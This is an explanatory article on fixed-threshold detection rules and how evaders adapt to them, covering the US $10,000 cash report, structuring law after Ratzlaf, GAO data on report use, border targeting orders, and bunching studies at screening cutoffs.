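# Fixed-threshold detection rules and the people who evade them

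## How a cutoff rule works and how an evader responds

A fixed-threshold detection rule compares a number, the score, with a cutoff and acts when the score falls on the wrong side of it. The score can be an amount of money, a distance or the output of a statistical model. For example, banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and spam filters score each message by how much it resembles known spam and block it if the score is too high. The cutoff is often called a "threshold" in laws and research papers.

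Such a rule can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a harmless case, called a false alarm, or let a harmful one through, called a miss. As long as the cases stay the same, moving the cutoff to reduce one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. If high scores are suspicious, for example, a lower cutoff catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

The cases a rule is applied to often change. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out that machine learning relies on new cases following the same distribution as old ones, which can fail once people know something about the rule used to judge them. Their example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success in class. Books are fairly cheap, so parents who hear of the rule can fill an attic with unread books. An adaptive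 evader is anyone who changes their behaviour or inputs in this way so that a rule does not flag them.

### Why rule-makers choose fixed lines

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares two ways of writing a legal command. The content of a rule is set before anyone acts, whereas an official decides the content of a standard afterwards, when judging what someone did. Rules typically take more work to create, while standards take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the officials who apply them. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule because they can easily work out what it requires.

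American banks must follow both rules and standards. The cash report is a rule, and a teller can apply it with a counting machine. The suspicious activity report is closer to a standard. A bank must file one only where it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect unlawful activity, according to *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), a note on official guidance by the law firm Orrick. The volume of transactions also pushes banks towards simple thresholds. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025), a study of money laundering with data from a Danish bank, notes that reviewing every transaction would be prohibitively expensive. Banks therefore have officers review only the alerts that software raises, and many of the alert systems still use simple thresholds.

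A rule this simple flags a car dealer who banks $11,000 from an honest sale but misses a drug seller who banks $8,000. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated with inflation. At a July 2026 hearing, Warren Davidson, who chairs a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, said that financial institutions file over 21 million cash reports a year, that nobody has ever adjusted the threshold for inflation, and that law enforcement looks at only 5.4% of the reports (House Financial Services Committee, *National Security, Illicit Finance, and International Financial Institutions Subcommittee Reviews Financial Crimes*). Davidson was arguing for change, and 5.4% is not the share of reports that concern a crime, but his figures give some idea of how many reports a simple rule can produce. The Treasury is considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks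 That Know Their Customers* (2026).

In *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, Fox and Goldin (2020) argue that tax law could often replace a sharp line with a sliding scale, so that a small change in someone's circumstances makes only a small change in how the law treats them. With a sharp line, a single dollar can sharply change that treatment, which gives people a reason to evade.

### What adaptation does to the alerts

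Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit. Its rule flags 90% of the illicit ones and 1% of the rest, producing 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false alarms. The alert precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct, is 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%. Precision is low even though the error rates look good, because honest transactions outnumber illicit ones by 999 to 1. If 10,000 of the million were illicit, the same rule would have a precision of about 48%.

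Now let two thirds of the evaders behind those 900 alerts find out where the cutoff is and slip below it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 900 | 300 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| All alerts | 10,890 | 10,290 |
| Misses | 100 | 700 |
| Alert precision | 8.3% | 2.9% |

The rule burdens honest customers as much as before but produces only a third as many correct alerts. The bank's staff now work through about 33 false alerts for each correct one, up from 11.

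Someone who watched only the usual totals might not notice the evasion. The number of alerts falls by less than 6%, and the share of all transactions that the rule sorts correctly falls from 98.99% to 98.93%. The number of misses rises much more sharply, but these are cases that the rule didn't flag for anyone to review.

The arithmetic leaves out two possibilities. Some evaders might give up instead of adapting, in which case the rule deters them without raising an alert. Honest customers may also move below the cutoff to avoid the paperwork, which reduces false alarms and improves precision without catching any more evaders.

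### The evasion band

The two-thirds figure was an assumption. How many evaders actually adapt depends on what they gain by it and on the evasion cost, which is the money, effort or effectiveness they give up to change the score.

Take a rule that flags every score above a cutoff T. An evader with score s gains B by escaping the flag, and pays c for each unit by which she lowers the score. To reach the cutoff she has to come down by s − T, at a cost of c(s − T). She moves if

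c(s − T) ≤ B, which is the same as s − T ≤ B/c.

Scores from T up to T + B/c form the evasion band, the range from which moving back across the cutoff is worthwhile for the evader.

Suppose a tax office audits every trader with yearly sales above $10,000. For one trader, escaping the audit is worth $500, and each dollar of sales she turns away loses her 25 cents of profit. The band above the cutoff in which she gains by cutting her sales is therefore $500/$0.25 = $2,000 wide. If she is heading for sales of $11,000, she can give up $250 of profit to gain $500, so she turns customers away. At $12,000 she breaks even. At $15,000, getting down to $10,000 would cost her $1,250, so she accepts the audit.

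Hardt and colleagues derive the same condition from a game in which the rule-maker publishes a rule and the other player then decides whether to alter the input. They count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so a changed outcome is worth 2, and the player moves only if the cheapest route to acceptance costs less than 2. (They assume that a player who would merely break even stays put, which matters only at the far edge of the band.)

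The band's width does not depend on the cutoff T, so raising or lowering T only moves the band. Only a smaller gain or a higher cost narrows it. Halving the trader's gain to $250 would cut the width of her band to $1,000, and so would doubling her cost to 50 cents.

The cost c depends on what the score measures. For the school's book count, it is the price of a second-hand book. Spam can be harder to change. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a message with a link to malware, which serves no purpose without the link. This protects a filter only to the extent that the filter relies on the link. If the filter adds four points for the link and four for a crude subject line, a spammer who needs to lose three points can keep the link and rewrite the subject line. When several features contribute to one score, c is the cost of changing the easiest one.

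People differ in B and c, so a real band has no sharp edge. An evader may also face a fixed cost, F, such as the effort of finding the cutoff, which reduces the band's width to (B − F)/c. Research costing $100 would narrow the trader's band from $2,000 to $1,600, and if F were more than B, she would not move.

### Splitting an amount

This model fits cases where the evader has to reduce the total amount. A trader who turns away sales loses them, and each further dollar turned away adds to the cost. A person with $45,000 in cash can instead split it into five deposits of $9,000, which keeps each one under a $10,000 line without giving up any of the money. At 25 cents per dollar, the band formula would put her cost of giving up $35,000 at $8,750 and predict that she accepts the report. If each extra deposit costs her $20 in time and travel, the four extra deposits actually cost her $80.

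Her cost now grows with the number of transactions, and distance from the cutoff affects it only by changing that number. A gain of $500 pays for 25 extra deposits at $20 each, 26 in all, so she could bring in up to $260,000 in lots of $10,000 before the report became the cheaper option. In the shrinking model she would have stopped at $12,000. The $260,000 estimate is somewhat generous because the American report applies to cash that adds up to more than $10,000 in one day, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. She would have to spread the deposits over many days, and a long series of them might look odd. Rule-makers can also add up deposits over periods longer than a day.

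Structuring, or smurfing, is breaking up cash transactions to avoid a report. Jensen and colleagues describe a rational money launderer as weighing the expected punishment (the chance of detection times the penalty) against the effort of splitting a sum and managing the pieces. Many tiny deposits are safe but laborious. A launderer who knows the exact cutoff can keep each deposit just under it and make as few as possible, so knowing the cutoff is worth money to a criminal.

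### How an evader learns the cutoff

The easiest way to learn a cutoff is to look it up. Anyone can find the $10,000 cutoff in American law, so the fixed cost F is close to zero. Rule-makers still have good reasons to publish cutoffs. People can plan around a cutoff only if they know it, and Hardt and colleagues note that regulation sometimes requires transparency.

Besides the public cutoff, banks set confidential alert cutoffs of their own, which can leak. Jensen and colleagues report that American banks generally set these below $10,000 because they know about splitting. But someone inside the bank knows the figure, and there are several documented cases of bank employees helping criminals launder money. Jensen and colleagues warn that confidentiality can therefore give a false sense of security.

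An evader can find a cutoff without an insider's help by probing, which means submitting trial inputs and watching what happens to them. If she knows that the cutoff lies between $0 and $10,000, she tries $5,000, then $2,500 or $7,500 depending on the result, halving the range each time. Seven trials leave a range about $78 wide. This works only where she can see the result. A spammer can send test messages to his own mailbox, but a bank customer can't see which transactions trigger an alert if the bank doesn't tell him.

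Hardt and colleagues conclude that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information may leak and outsiders can often infer it from outcomes, though they allow that some rules may need it. Even partial secrecy has some value in the band model. If the trader knew only that the audit line lay somewhere between $9,000 and $10,000, she would have to come down to $9,000 to be safe. The extra $1,000 reduction would cost her $250, and she would bother only if her sales were heading for $11,000 or less, which halves the band above the true cutoff.

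### Bunching

If enough people move to the favourable side of a cutoff, the data will show bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on that side. To judge whether a concentration is unusual, an analyst needs the counterfactual distribution, which is how cases would be distributed if nobody responded to the cutoff. The following example uses 570 invented traders who face the $10,000 audit line.

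| Yearly sales | If nobody responded | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,001–9,000 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| $9,001–10,000 | 110 | 200 | +90 |
| $10,001–11,000 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| $11,001–12,000 | 90 | 60 | −30 |
| $12,001–13,000 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| $13,001–14,000 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Without a response, the number of traders falls smoothly as sales rise. The observed column shows 90 extra traders just below the cutoff and 90 missing just above it. The shortfall is largest next to the cutoff, where traders had the least to give up, and ends at $12,000, the edge of the band. Some traders remain just above the cutoff because they don't know about it, don't mind an audit or can't control their sales that precisely.

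Splitting a deposit changes the distribution differently. If someone replaces one deposit of $45,000 with five of $9,000, one deposit disappears from far above the threshold and five appear below it, so the excess below the threshold is larger than the shortfall above it.

In real data only the observed column exists, so analysts have to estimate the other, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the cases far from the cutoff. Even a good estimate can only indicate how many traders moved. Of the 200 traders in the crowded row, 110 would have been there anyway, and analysts can't use sales figures to tell them apart from the 90 who moved.

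### Evasion, avoidance and round numbers

Those 90 may have done nothing wrong either. A trader who turns customers away to stay small is avoiding the threshold lawfully. Hardt and colleagues call this "gaming", meaning methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules but give an advantage the rule-maker didn't intend. A trader who sells $11,000 worth of goods and declares $9,900 is evading the threshold illegally, but adds to the same hump. Structuring is harder to classify, because each deposit may be ordinary and the purpose behind the series makes it an offence. In 1986 Congress outlawed splitting transactions to avoid the cash threshold.

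Other clusters have nothing to do with any rule. People often choose round numbers when they set prices, withdraw savings or repay a relative, and rule-makers often choose them for cutoffs. The rule's wording determines which side of the cutoff such a cluster falls on. The American cash report applies only above $10,000, so a deposit of exactly $10,000 doesn't trigger it and can be mistaken for bunching. Jensen and colleagues study alerts on any transaction at or above the cutoff, and a $10,000 cutoff worded that way would catch the same deposit. An analyst can check for similar spikes at $5,000 and $15,000, where there is no cutoff. If they appear, habit is the more likely explanation.

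With a single customer, a bank has no distribution to examine, and the amount is weak evidence of motive. In October 2025, the federal regulator of credit unions (NCUA), the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the banking regulators issued joint guidance on transactions at or near $10,000. A bank does not have to file a suspicious activity report on them if it has no information that the customer designed them to evade reporting (NCUA, 2025). A bank would presumably have such information if a customer asked the teller where the limit was and then took back $1,500 of the cash on the counter.

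## The $10,000 cash report in the United States

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 in response to criminals' increasing use of banks, and let the Treasury decide which cash transactions must be reported. The Treasury set the cutoff at $10,000 in 1972, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Banks, casinos and money services businesses (firms that cash paychecks or wire money, for example) must file the cash report, officially called the currency transaction report. It gives the customer's name, address and taxpayer number and details of the transaction, and investigators can search for it in a federal database.

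The Act let the Treasury require reports from customers too, but the Treasury required them only from the institutions. A customer who kept each deposit below $10,000 therefore broke no filing duty. The 1986 ban on structuring made it illegal to do this for the purpose of evading the report. From then on, a structurer risked up to five years in prison, in addition to the $20 in time and travel that an extra deposit cost in the earlier example.

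### What a structurer has to know

The penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", and courts disagreed about what a willful structurer had to know. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994). According to the ruling, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada, in October 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report the cash but not a cashier's check, which a bank issues against its own funds. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. When he learned that banks also had to report cash, he bought several cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

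The trial judge told the jury that prosecutors had to prove that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' reporting duty and tried to get around it, but not that he knew splitting the money was illegal. The jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the ban on structuring already covered only people who meant to evade the report, so the word "willfully" would add nothing if that intent were enough for a conviction. Appeals courts had also consistently required a purpose to disobey the law when they applied the same word to neighbouring reporting rules.

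The government argued that ordinary people don't structure innocently. Ginsburg replied that a small business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce her risk of a tax audit. Other people might split deposits because they fear a report could attract burglars, or to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also quoted an old illustration in which someone who owes $20 lawfully avoids a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more by writing two checks for $10.

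The ruling made convictions harder to obtain because a customer could easily know about the cutoff without knowing about the ban. The Treasury had considered making banks tell their customers about the ban but withdrew the proposal in 1989.

Congress responded within the year with an Act of September 1994 that gave structuring its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully" and is now part of the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant knew about the report and meant to evade it, but they no longer have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. Ginsburg's business owner would therefore be guilty even if she had never heard of the ban. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the structuring accompanies another crime or forms part of a pattern of illegal activity involving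 more than $100,000 in a year.

### The layers around the cutoff

Since 1987, banks have had to add up cash transactions, including those at different branches and cash machines, when they know that the transactions are by or for the same person on the same business day. A customer can no longer avoid a report by taking $6,000 to one branch in the morning and $6,000 to another in the afternoon if the bank connects the two visits. The customer can still avoid a report by waiting until the next day to bring the second $6,000.

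That would keep her below the reporting cutoff, but it could still be a crime. Under the definition in FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual federal examiners use to inspect banks, a person can structure with cash "in any amount", at one or more institutions and on one or more days. The deposits need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. Whether they count as structuring depends on their purpose. In Kaplow's terms, Congress has surrounded a rule with a standard. Lowering each deposit from $9,900 to $7,000 does not make the series legal, although it may make it harder to spot.

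A bank has to infer a customer's purpose from the pattern of transactions. FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should not assume that this is structuring, but it may need to look at the account's history and what it knows about the customer. Sometimes the splitting happens before the money reaches the bank. A customer might deposit a bundle of money orders with consecutive numbers and the same handwriting, which suggests that someone bought them in small lots to stay below a cutoff.

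Institutions must also verify and record the identity of anyone who uses $3,000 or more in cash to buy money orders or cashier's checks. Congress passed this requirement in November 1988, about three weeks after Ratzlaf visited the Reno banks. Evaders can stay below this threshold too, and FFIEC warns bank staff to look for purchases just under $3,000.

A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects structuring that involves at least $5,000, whether in one transaction or several related ones. Congress authorised these reports in 1992. FinCEN's ruling *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) explains how they fit with the cash report. Deposits of $9,900 on different days don't count towards a single cash report, but they can together require a suspicious activity report.

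The person who splits $45,000 into five deposits of $9,000 avoids the cash report, but her total is well above the $5,000 threshold if the bank connects the deposits. Smaller deposits wouldn't get her below that threshold, because they would still total $45,000. She can only try to keep the bank from connecting them, for instance by using more banks or sending other people, which makes evasion harder.

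### Lower cutoffs along the border

The Treasury can also lower the cutoff in a particular area by issuing a geographic targeting order, if it has reasonable grounds to think that extra reporting there is necessary. An order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed. Since 2001 the ban on structuring has also covered attempts to evade these orders.

In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). The government presented the order as a measure against drug cartels. After businesses challenged it in court, FinCEN issued a new order in September 2025 covering cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000.

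Lowering the cutoff makes splitting more work. Someone who wants to send $9,000 without a report could do so in one transaction under the ordinary rule, but would need ten under the $1,000 order and 45 under the $200 order. She could instead drive to a business outside the listed ZIP codes and send the money all at once. FinCEN publishes the list, so it is easy to find out where to drive. A local cutoff therefore hinders criminals less when there is a business nearby that it doesn't cover.

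The lower cutoff also produces far more false alarms. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Blocks FinCEN’s Border Geographic Targeting Order* describes a family-run shop in San Diego where most customers have no bank account and come in to cash paychecks or wire money to relatives. The $200 cutoff covered about 99% of the shop's monthly transactions. The owner said in her lawsuit that the reports would take an extra 14 to 17 hours of work a day, and that she lost between 50% and 60% of her customers in the one week the order was in force. These are a litigant's estimates, but a cutoff that flags 99% of transactions can do little to separate suspicious ones from ordinary ones.

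On July 13, 2026, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a lower court's decision to block the $200 order. The majority found that the order covered so many unnamed businesses that it was probably a general rule. The law allowed FinCEN to issue only orders, not general rules, and a general rule would have required public notice and a chance to comment. The judges also found that FinCEN had probably failed to consider what compliance would cost.

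FinCEN kept the $1,000 cutoff in the meantime. A renewal in March 2026 covered parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas until September 2, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The next order took effect the following day and runs until March 1, 2027. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists ZIP codes in five counties in Texas and three in New Mexico, and exempts businesses that still have a court injunction against the $200 order. Arizona and California, both in the Ninth Circuit, are no longer on the list. FinCEN did not explain the change when it announced the order.

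### What investigators do with the reports

For its 2024 study, GAO analysed FinCEN's data on cash reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023. It also surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, of which 197 replied, and interviewed officials and representatives of 13 banks and credit unions.

Institutions filed about 167 million reports over the ten years. The annual number rose from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in fiscal 2023, and inflation may explain part of the increase. If the Treasury had adjusted the cutoff for inflation since 1972, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO found that an adjusted cutoff would have reduced filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Even a cutoff of $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports filed in fiscal 2023.

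These counts assume that people would have made the same transactions under a higher cutoff. Some people who now split their cash would presumably stop. With a cutoff of $72,880, a person who now makes eight deposits of $9,000 could deposit all $72,000 at once and stay below it.

The number of reports investigators use is harder to establish. FinCEN's online portal records each time an agency accesses a report, but several large agencies also download the data into their own systems. GAO's figures vary depending on which reports they include and how long investigators had to access them.

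| Reports counted | Where and when agencies accessed them | Share accessed |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 2014–2023 | Portal, by the end of 2023 | 5.4% |
| Filed 2014–2020 | Portal, within 3 years of filing | 5.7% |
| Filed 2014–2018 | Portal, within 5 years | 6.6% |
| Filed 2014 | Portal, within 9 years | 7.6% |
| Filed 2014–2023 | Portal or agencies' own systems, during 2023 only | Under 3% |

The 5.4% figure, which Davidson quoted at the 2026 hearing, understates the share of reports that investigators eventually access, because some of the reports were less than a year old. It also leaves out access through the agencies' own systems. The last figure includes that access but covers only one year of use.

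Access is an imperfect measure of use, too. An investigator can download up to 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them, or read the main details on a page of search results without leaving a record of access. GAO found that agencies had accessed 52% of reports naming more than 50 parties during 2023, compared with 2.3% of all reports. The long reports may simply match more searches because they contain more names, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they are more useful.

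Agencies also accessed about 3.4% of reports above $50,000, compared with 2.2% of those below. If investigators had little use for small transactions, the gap would probably be wider. A higher cutoff would remove reports that agencies are somewhat less likely to access, but small reports are so numerous that it would also remove many that agencies do access.

GAO estimates from the survey that 96% of the agencies used cash reports between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. This is compatible with the low access figures because investigators mainly search the reports for people they already suspect, and a large archive can be useful for that even if most of it goes unread. An estimated 67% of agencies also used the reports at least occasionally to identify a need for new investigations.

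About 90% of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead of cash reports, and 64% said they could have done so with similar efficiency. Evidence on results is scarce. From 2020 to 2022, the criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, traced an average of about 35 cases a year to cash reports, but few other agencies keep such records.

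### Does avoiding the report leave a trace?

Most of the law enforcement officials GAO interviewed stressed that criminals know about the cash report and change their behaviour to avoid it. Many of them considered this an advantage for investigators, because the attempts to avoid the report stand out. A single deposit of $45,000 could come from selling a car, while five deposits of $9,000 in two weeks suggest that someone is trying to stay below the $10,000 cutoff.

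Banks' suspicious activity reports listed more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Agencies accessed reports on structuring through the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. That number may include repeat visits to the same report, and we can't tell from it how many led to a case.

In a 2008 survey, GAO asked respondents whether their agencies' final actions, such as prosecutions, were more likely to be based on evidence of structuring or on information in the cash reports.

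| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely on structuring | 17 | 21.5% |
| Equally likely on either | 16 | 20.3% |
| More likely on the cash reports | 25 | 31.6% |
| Don't know | 17 | 21.5% |
| Not applicable | 4 | 5.1% |

Of the 58 who made a comparison, 33 rated structuring at least as highly as the reports. This supports the idea that avoidance leaves useful evidence. But the largest single group chose the reports, so evidently not all criminals stay below the cutoff. The survey recorded only what 79 respondents believed about their agencies' work. A count of actual cases would be better evidence, but GAO's later study shows that few agencies could supply one.

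A well-known cutoff can also help prosecutors, who must prove that a structurer knew about the report and meant to evade it. Officials from Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency that handles many money laundering cases, told GAO that a higher cutoff could make this knowledge harder to prove. They didn't explain why in the study, but one possible reason is that people have had more than fifty years to learn the present figure.

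The argument has a gap, though, because banks report only the structuring they notice. The 900,000 instances therefore can't show what share of structurers the banks miss.

Some launderers can avoid structuring altogether. According to the FFIEC, they can smuggle cash out of the country or mix it with the deposits of a legitimate business. A restaurant owner who adds drug money to his takings can deposit $15,000 at a time. The bank files a cash report, but it looks like those of other restaurants, and investigators accessed only 1.6% of reports on restaurants and bars in 2023. The trace argument is strongest for people with a lot of cash and no business to account for it.

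It also supports having a cutoff more clearly than it supports this particular one. At $72,880, a criminal with $70,000 could deposit it all at once without triggering a cash report or leaving a series of split deposits, though the bank might still find a cash deposit that large suspicious. A criminal with $500,000 would still have to split the money, but into far fewer deposits, so the bank would have less of a pattern to notice.

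### The cost to lawful customers

The main argument against the current $10,000 cutoff is that it makes banks file too many reports on people who have done nothing wrong. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that cash reports largely reflect lawful activity. Among reports that name an industry, the most common industries are food shops, restaurants and petrol stations, which all take a lot of cash.

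Estimates of the cost of filing vary widely. GAO calculated from FinCEN's figures that each report costs about $3.40 to file, or about $71 million for the 20.9 million reports filed in fiscal 2023. Three bank and credit union representatives found FinCEN's estimates reasonable. Others put the cost at $10 to $81 a report, which would total $209 million to $1.7 billion. The higher estimates include checks by managers and compliance staff. They come from a small group with an interest in looser rules, so $1.7 billion is better treated as an extreme than as a likely figure.

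Banks can exempt some customers from the reports, but many rarely do. Large banks told GAO that exempting a customer takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. Smaller institutions said many of their business customers didn't qualify. Adding up transactions is also difficult. Some banks record who makes any deposit of $500 or more in case the day's total passes $10,000, and one large bank had dealt with reports that named more than 750 parties.

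For most customers, a cash report has no further consequences. But bank representatives told GAO that some customers cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones because they don't want to give their personal details. Splitting a transaction to avoid the report may be a federal crime, even if the customer only wants privacy, and the bank has to report its suspicion.

The government prosecuted Ratzlaf without claiming that the money was dirty. Its lawyers accused him in their brief of failing to declare gambling income, but they had not charged him with that. The U.S. Supreme Court also mentioned a case in which the government tried to confiscate a cash gift. The recipient had deposited it in amounts under $10,000, partly to protect the privacy of the donor, an elderly woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house, and partly for fear of burglars. A trial court ruled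 for the government without a trial, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1992 because a jury might believe the recipient's explanation.

These cases show that structuring law can reach people with lawful money, but not how often it does. They also show a tension between the two arguments. Splitting leaves useful evidence only if banks report it and the law treats it seriously, but those same measures put people with harmless reasons for splitting at risk. Abolishing the cash report for amounts between $10,000 and $20,000 would spare many of them, since they would no longer have a report to avoid, but it would also spare criminals with similar sums.

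Another approach is to define suspicious activity more carefully. Under the joint guidance of October 2025, amounts near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The guidance does not change the cash report or the crime of structuring, but it gives banks less reason to file suspicious activity reports merely to protect themselves.

### Plans to raise the cutoff

GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, either by raising the cutoff or by exempting more customers. FinCEN agreed. IRS criminal investigators objected that a higher cutoff would seriously harm their work, and an estimated 76% of agencies in GAO's survey thought it would harm their ability to fight crime. About half thought a lower cutoff would help them.

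GAO asked 13 banks and credit unions which alternative to the current cash reports would reduce their work most. Seven chose to replace the reports entirely with suspicious activity reports, and the other six preferred to send FinCEN data on every cash transaction without filling in a form. The second option would leave evaders with no cutoff to stay under, but it would also give the government a record of every customer's cash transactions, including those far below the current threshold. Most of the privacy groups and think tanks that GAO interviewed already opposed collecting personal information for the current reports.

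Congress required the Treasury to review the cutoff by January 2022, but the Treasury missed the deadline. In July 2026, FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers that senior Treasury officials were discussing the cutoffs (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). A related rule proposal included no changes to them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the Treasury was considering raising the cutoffs and taking into account how long a bank had known its client, according to PYMNTS. He later spoke of "threshold increases based on customer tenure" to relieve community banks, but gave no figures or timetable.

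Considering how long a customer has held an account could make evasion harder, because a criminal can split a deposit in an afternoon but can't make a new account older. He could, however, pay someone with an old account to deposit the money for him. The restaurant owner who mixes drug money with his takings may also have been a customer for decades, and would then get the higher cutoff automatically. How well the plan works against evaders would therefore depend on whether banks still watch old accounts for changes in behaviour.

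FinCEN has since dropped two plans for new reporting or recordkeeping at fixed amounts. In October 2026 it withdrew a 2020 proposal to require reports on transactions above $10,000 with cryptocurrency wallets that people hold without an intermediary (National Law Review, *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules*). In November it abandoned a plan to lower the amount at which institutions must collect identifying information on cross-border transfers (Keely, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, 2026). A new proposal issued on November 17 deals only with how banks identify the owners of corporate customers (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026) and would leave the $10,000 cutoff unchanged.

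## Public and confidential cutoffs in transaction screening

The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions in the United States is public, but banks try to keep their own alert cutoffs secret. If secrecy works, transactions should cluster just below published cutoffs but not below confidential ones. Two studies have looked for this clustering with similar statistical methods, one at a published cutoff and the other at two confidential ones.

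Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, studied cryptocurrency exchanges, which trade Bitcoin and similar currencies for ordinary money. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, told exchanges to screen anyone making a transaction of at least 1,000 dollars or euros by collecting and verifying information about their identity and income. FATF's 37 member states agreed to adopt the standards within a year.

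Jensen and colleagues studied Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. Its confidential cutoffs help decide which transactions its staff review.

### How bunching estimation works

Bunching estimation is a way to reconstruct the counterfactual distribution, which was given in the invented example of 570 traders but is missing from real data. Nershi's version follows a procedure that Chetty, Friedman and colleagues applied to Danish tax records in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*.

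She first sorts trades into bins 10 dollars or euros wide, from 750 to 1,250. Cⱼ is the number of trades in bin j, and Zⱼ is the bin's position, counted in bins from the cutoff.

She then fits a smooth curve to the counts while leaving out the ten bins between 900 and 1,000, because any bunching would distort them. In her two worked examples the curve is a third-degree polynomial:

Cⱼ = β₀ + β₁Zⱼ + β₂Zⱼ² + β₃Zⱼ³ + γⱼ + εⱼ

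Only the ten excluded bins have a γⱼ. It absorbs whatever the count in that bin happens to be, so the bin has no influence on the curve. The εⱼ are the errors, the amounts by which the other bins miss the curve. Without γⱼ and εⱼ, the formula gives the counterfactual distribution, including an estimate for the ten bins she left out:

Ĉⱼ = β₀ + β₁Zⱼ + β₂Zⱼ² + β₃Zⱼ³

The excess, B, is the number of trades in the ten bins beyond what the curve predicts. To compare large exchanges with small ones, she divides it by the average predicted count per bin:

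B = sum of (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ) over the ten bins

b = B / (average of Ĉⱼ over the ten bins)

Finally, she uses bootstrapping to estimate how much b could vary by chance. She draws a new set of errors at random from the errors of the fit, recalculates b, and repeats this 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the 1,000 results is the standard error of b.

The calculation assumes that trades would have followed a smooth curve without the cutoff. People's preference for round numbers could violate that assumption, so Nershi repeats the calculation at 500 and 1,500, where no screening begins. An excess below these placebo cutoffs would suggest a cause other than screening.

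### Exchanges with different screening rules

Nershi collected about 150 million trades from 66 exchanges between July 1 and September 3, 2020. She took them directly from the exchanges because many exchanges inflate the volumes they report to data websites. Her final sample covers trades of Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two most traded cryptocurrencies, on 22 exchanges.

Countries had adopted the FATF standards in different ways by then, so she could compare three groups of exchanges.

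| Whom the exchange had to screen | Examples | Significant bunching just below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers trading 1,000 or more | Japan, Estonia | In five of six combinations of cryptocurrency and ordinary currency |
| Every customer | United States, Australia | None |
| Nobody | Turkey | None |

A customer gains nothing by staying below 1,000 if the exchange screens everyone or no one, and trades don't bunch below 1,000 on either kind of exchange. This comparison is better evidence than any single estimate because it addresses several rival explanations at once. If people just liked trades of $950, they should like them on Turkish exchanges too. Selling a round quantity of cryptocurrency can also put a trade just below the cutoff, as when someone sells exactly 0.1 Bitcoin at a price of $9,500 per Bitcoin, but this should happen whatever the screening rule.

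The exchange Extstock, which was based in the United Kingdom, allows a more detailed check because it screened trades starting at 1,000 euros, even when the customer received dollars. An early draft of the study, *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?* (Nershi, 2020), reports that trades from Ethereum to euros bunched just below 1,000 euros. Trades from Ethereum to dollars bunched around $1,115, which is not a round number but was just under 1,000 euros at the time. Trades from Ethereum to Bitcoin needed no screening and did not bunch at that value.

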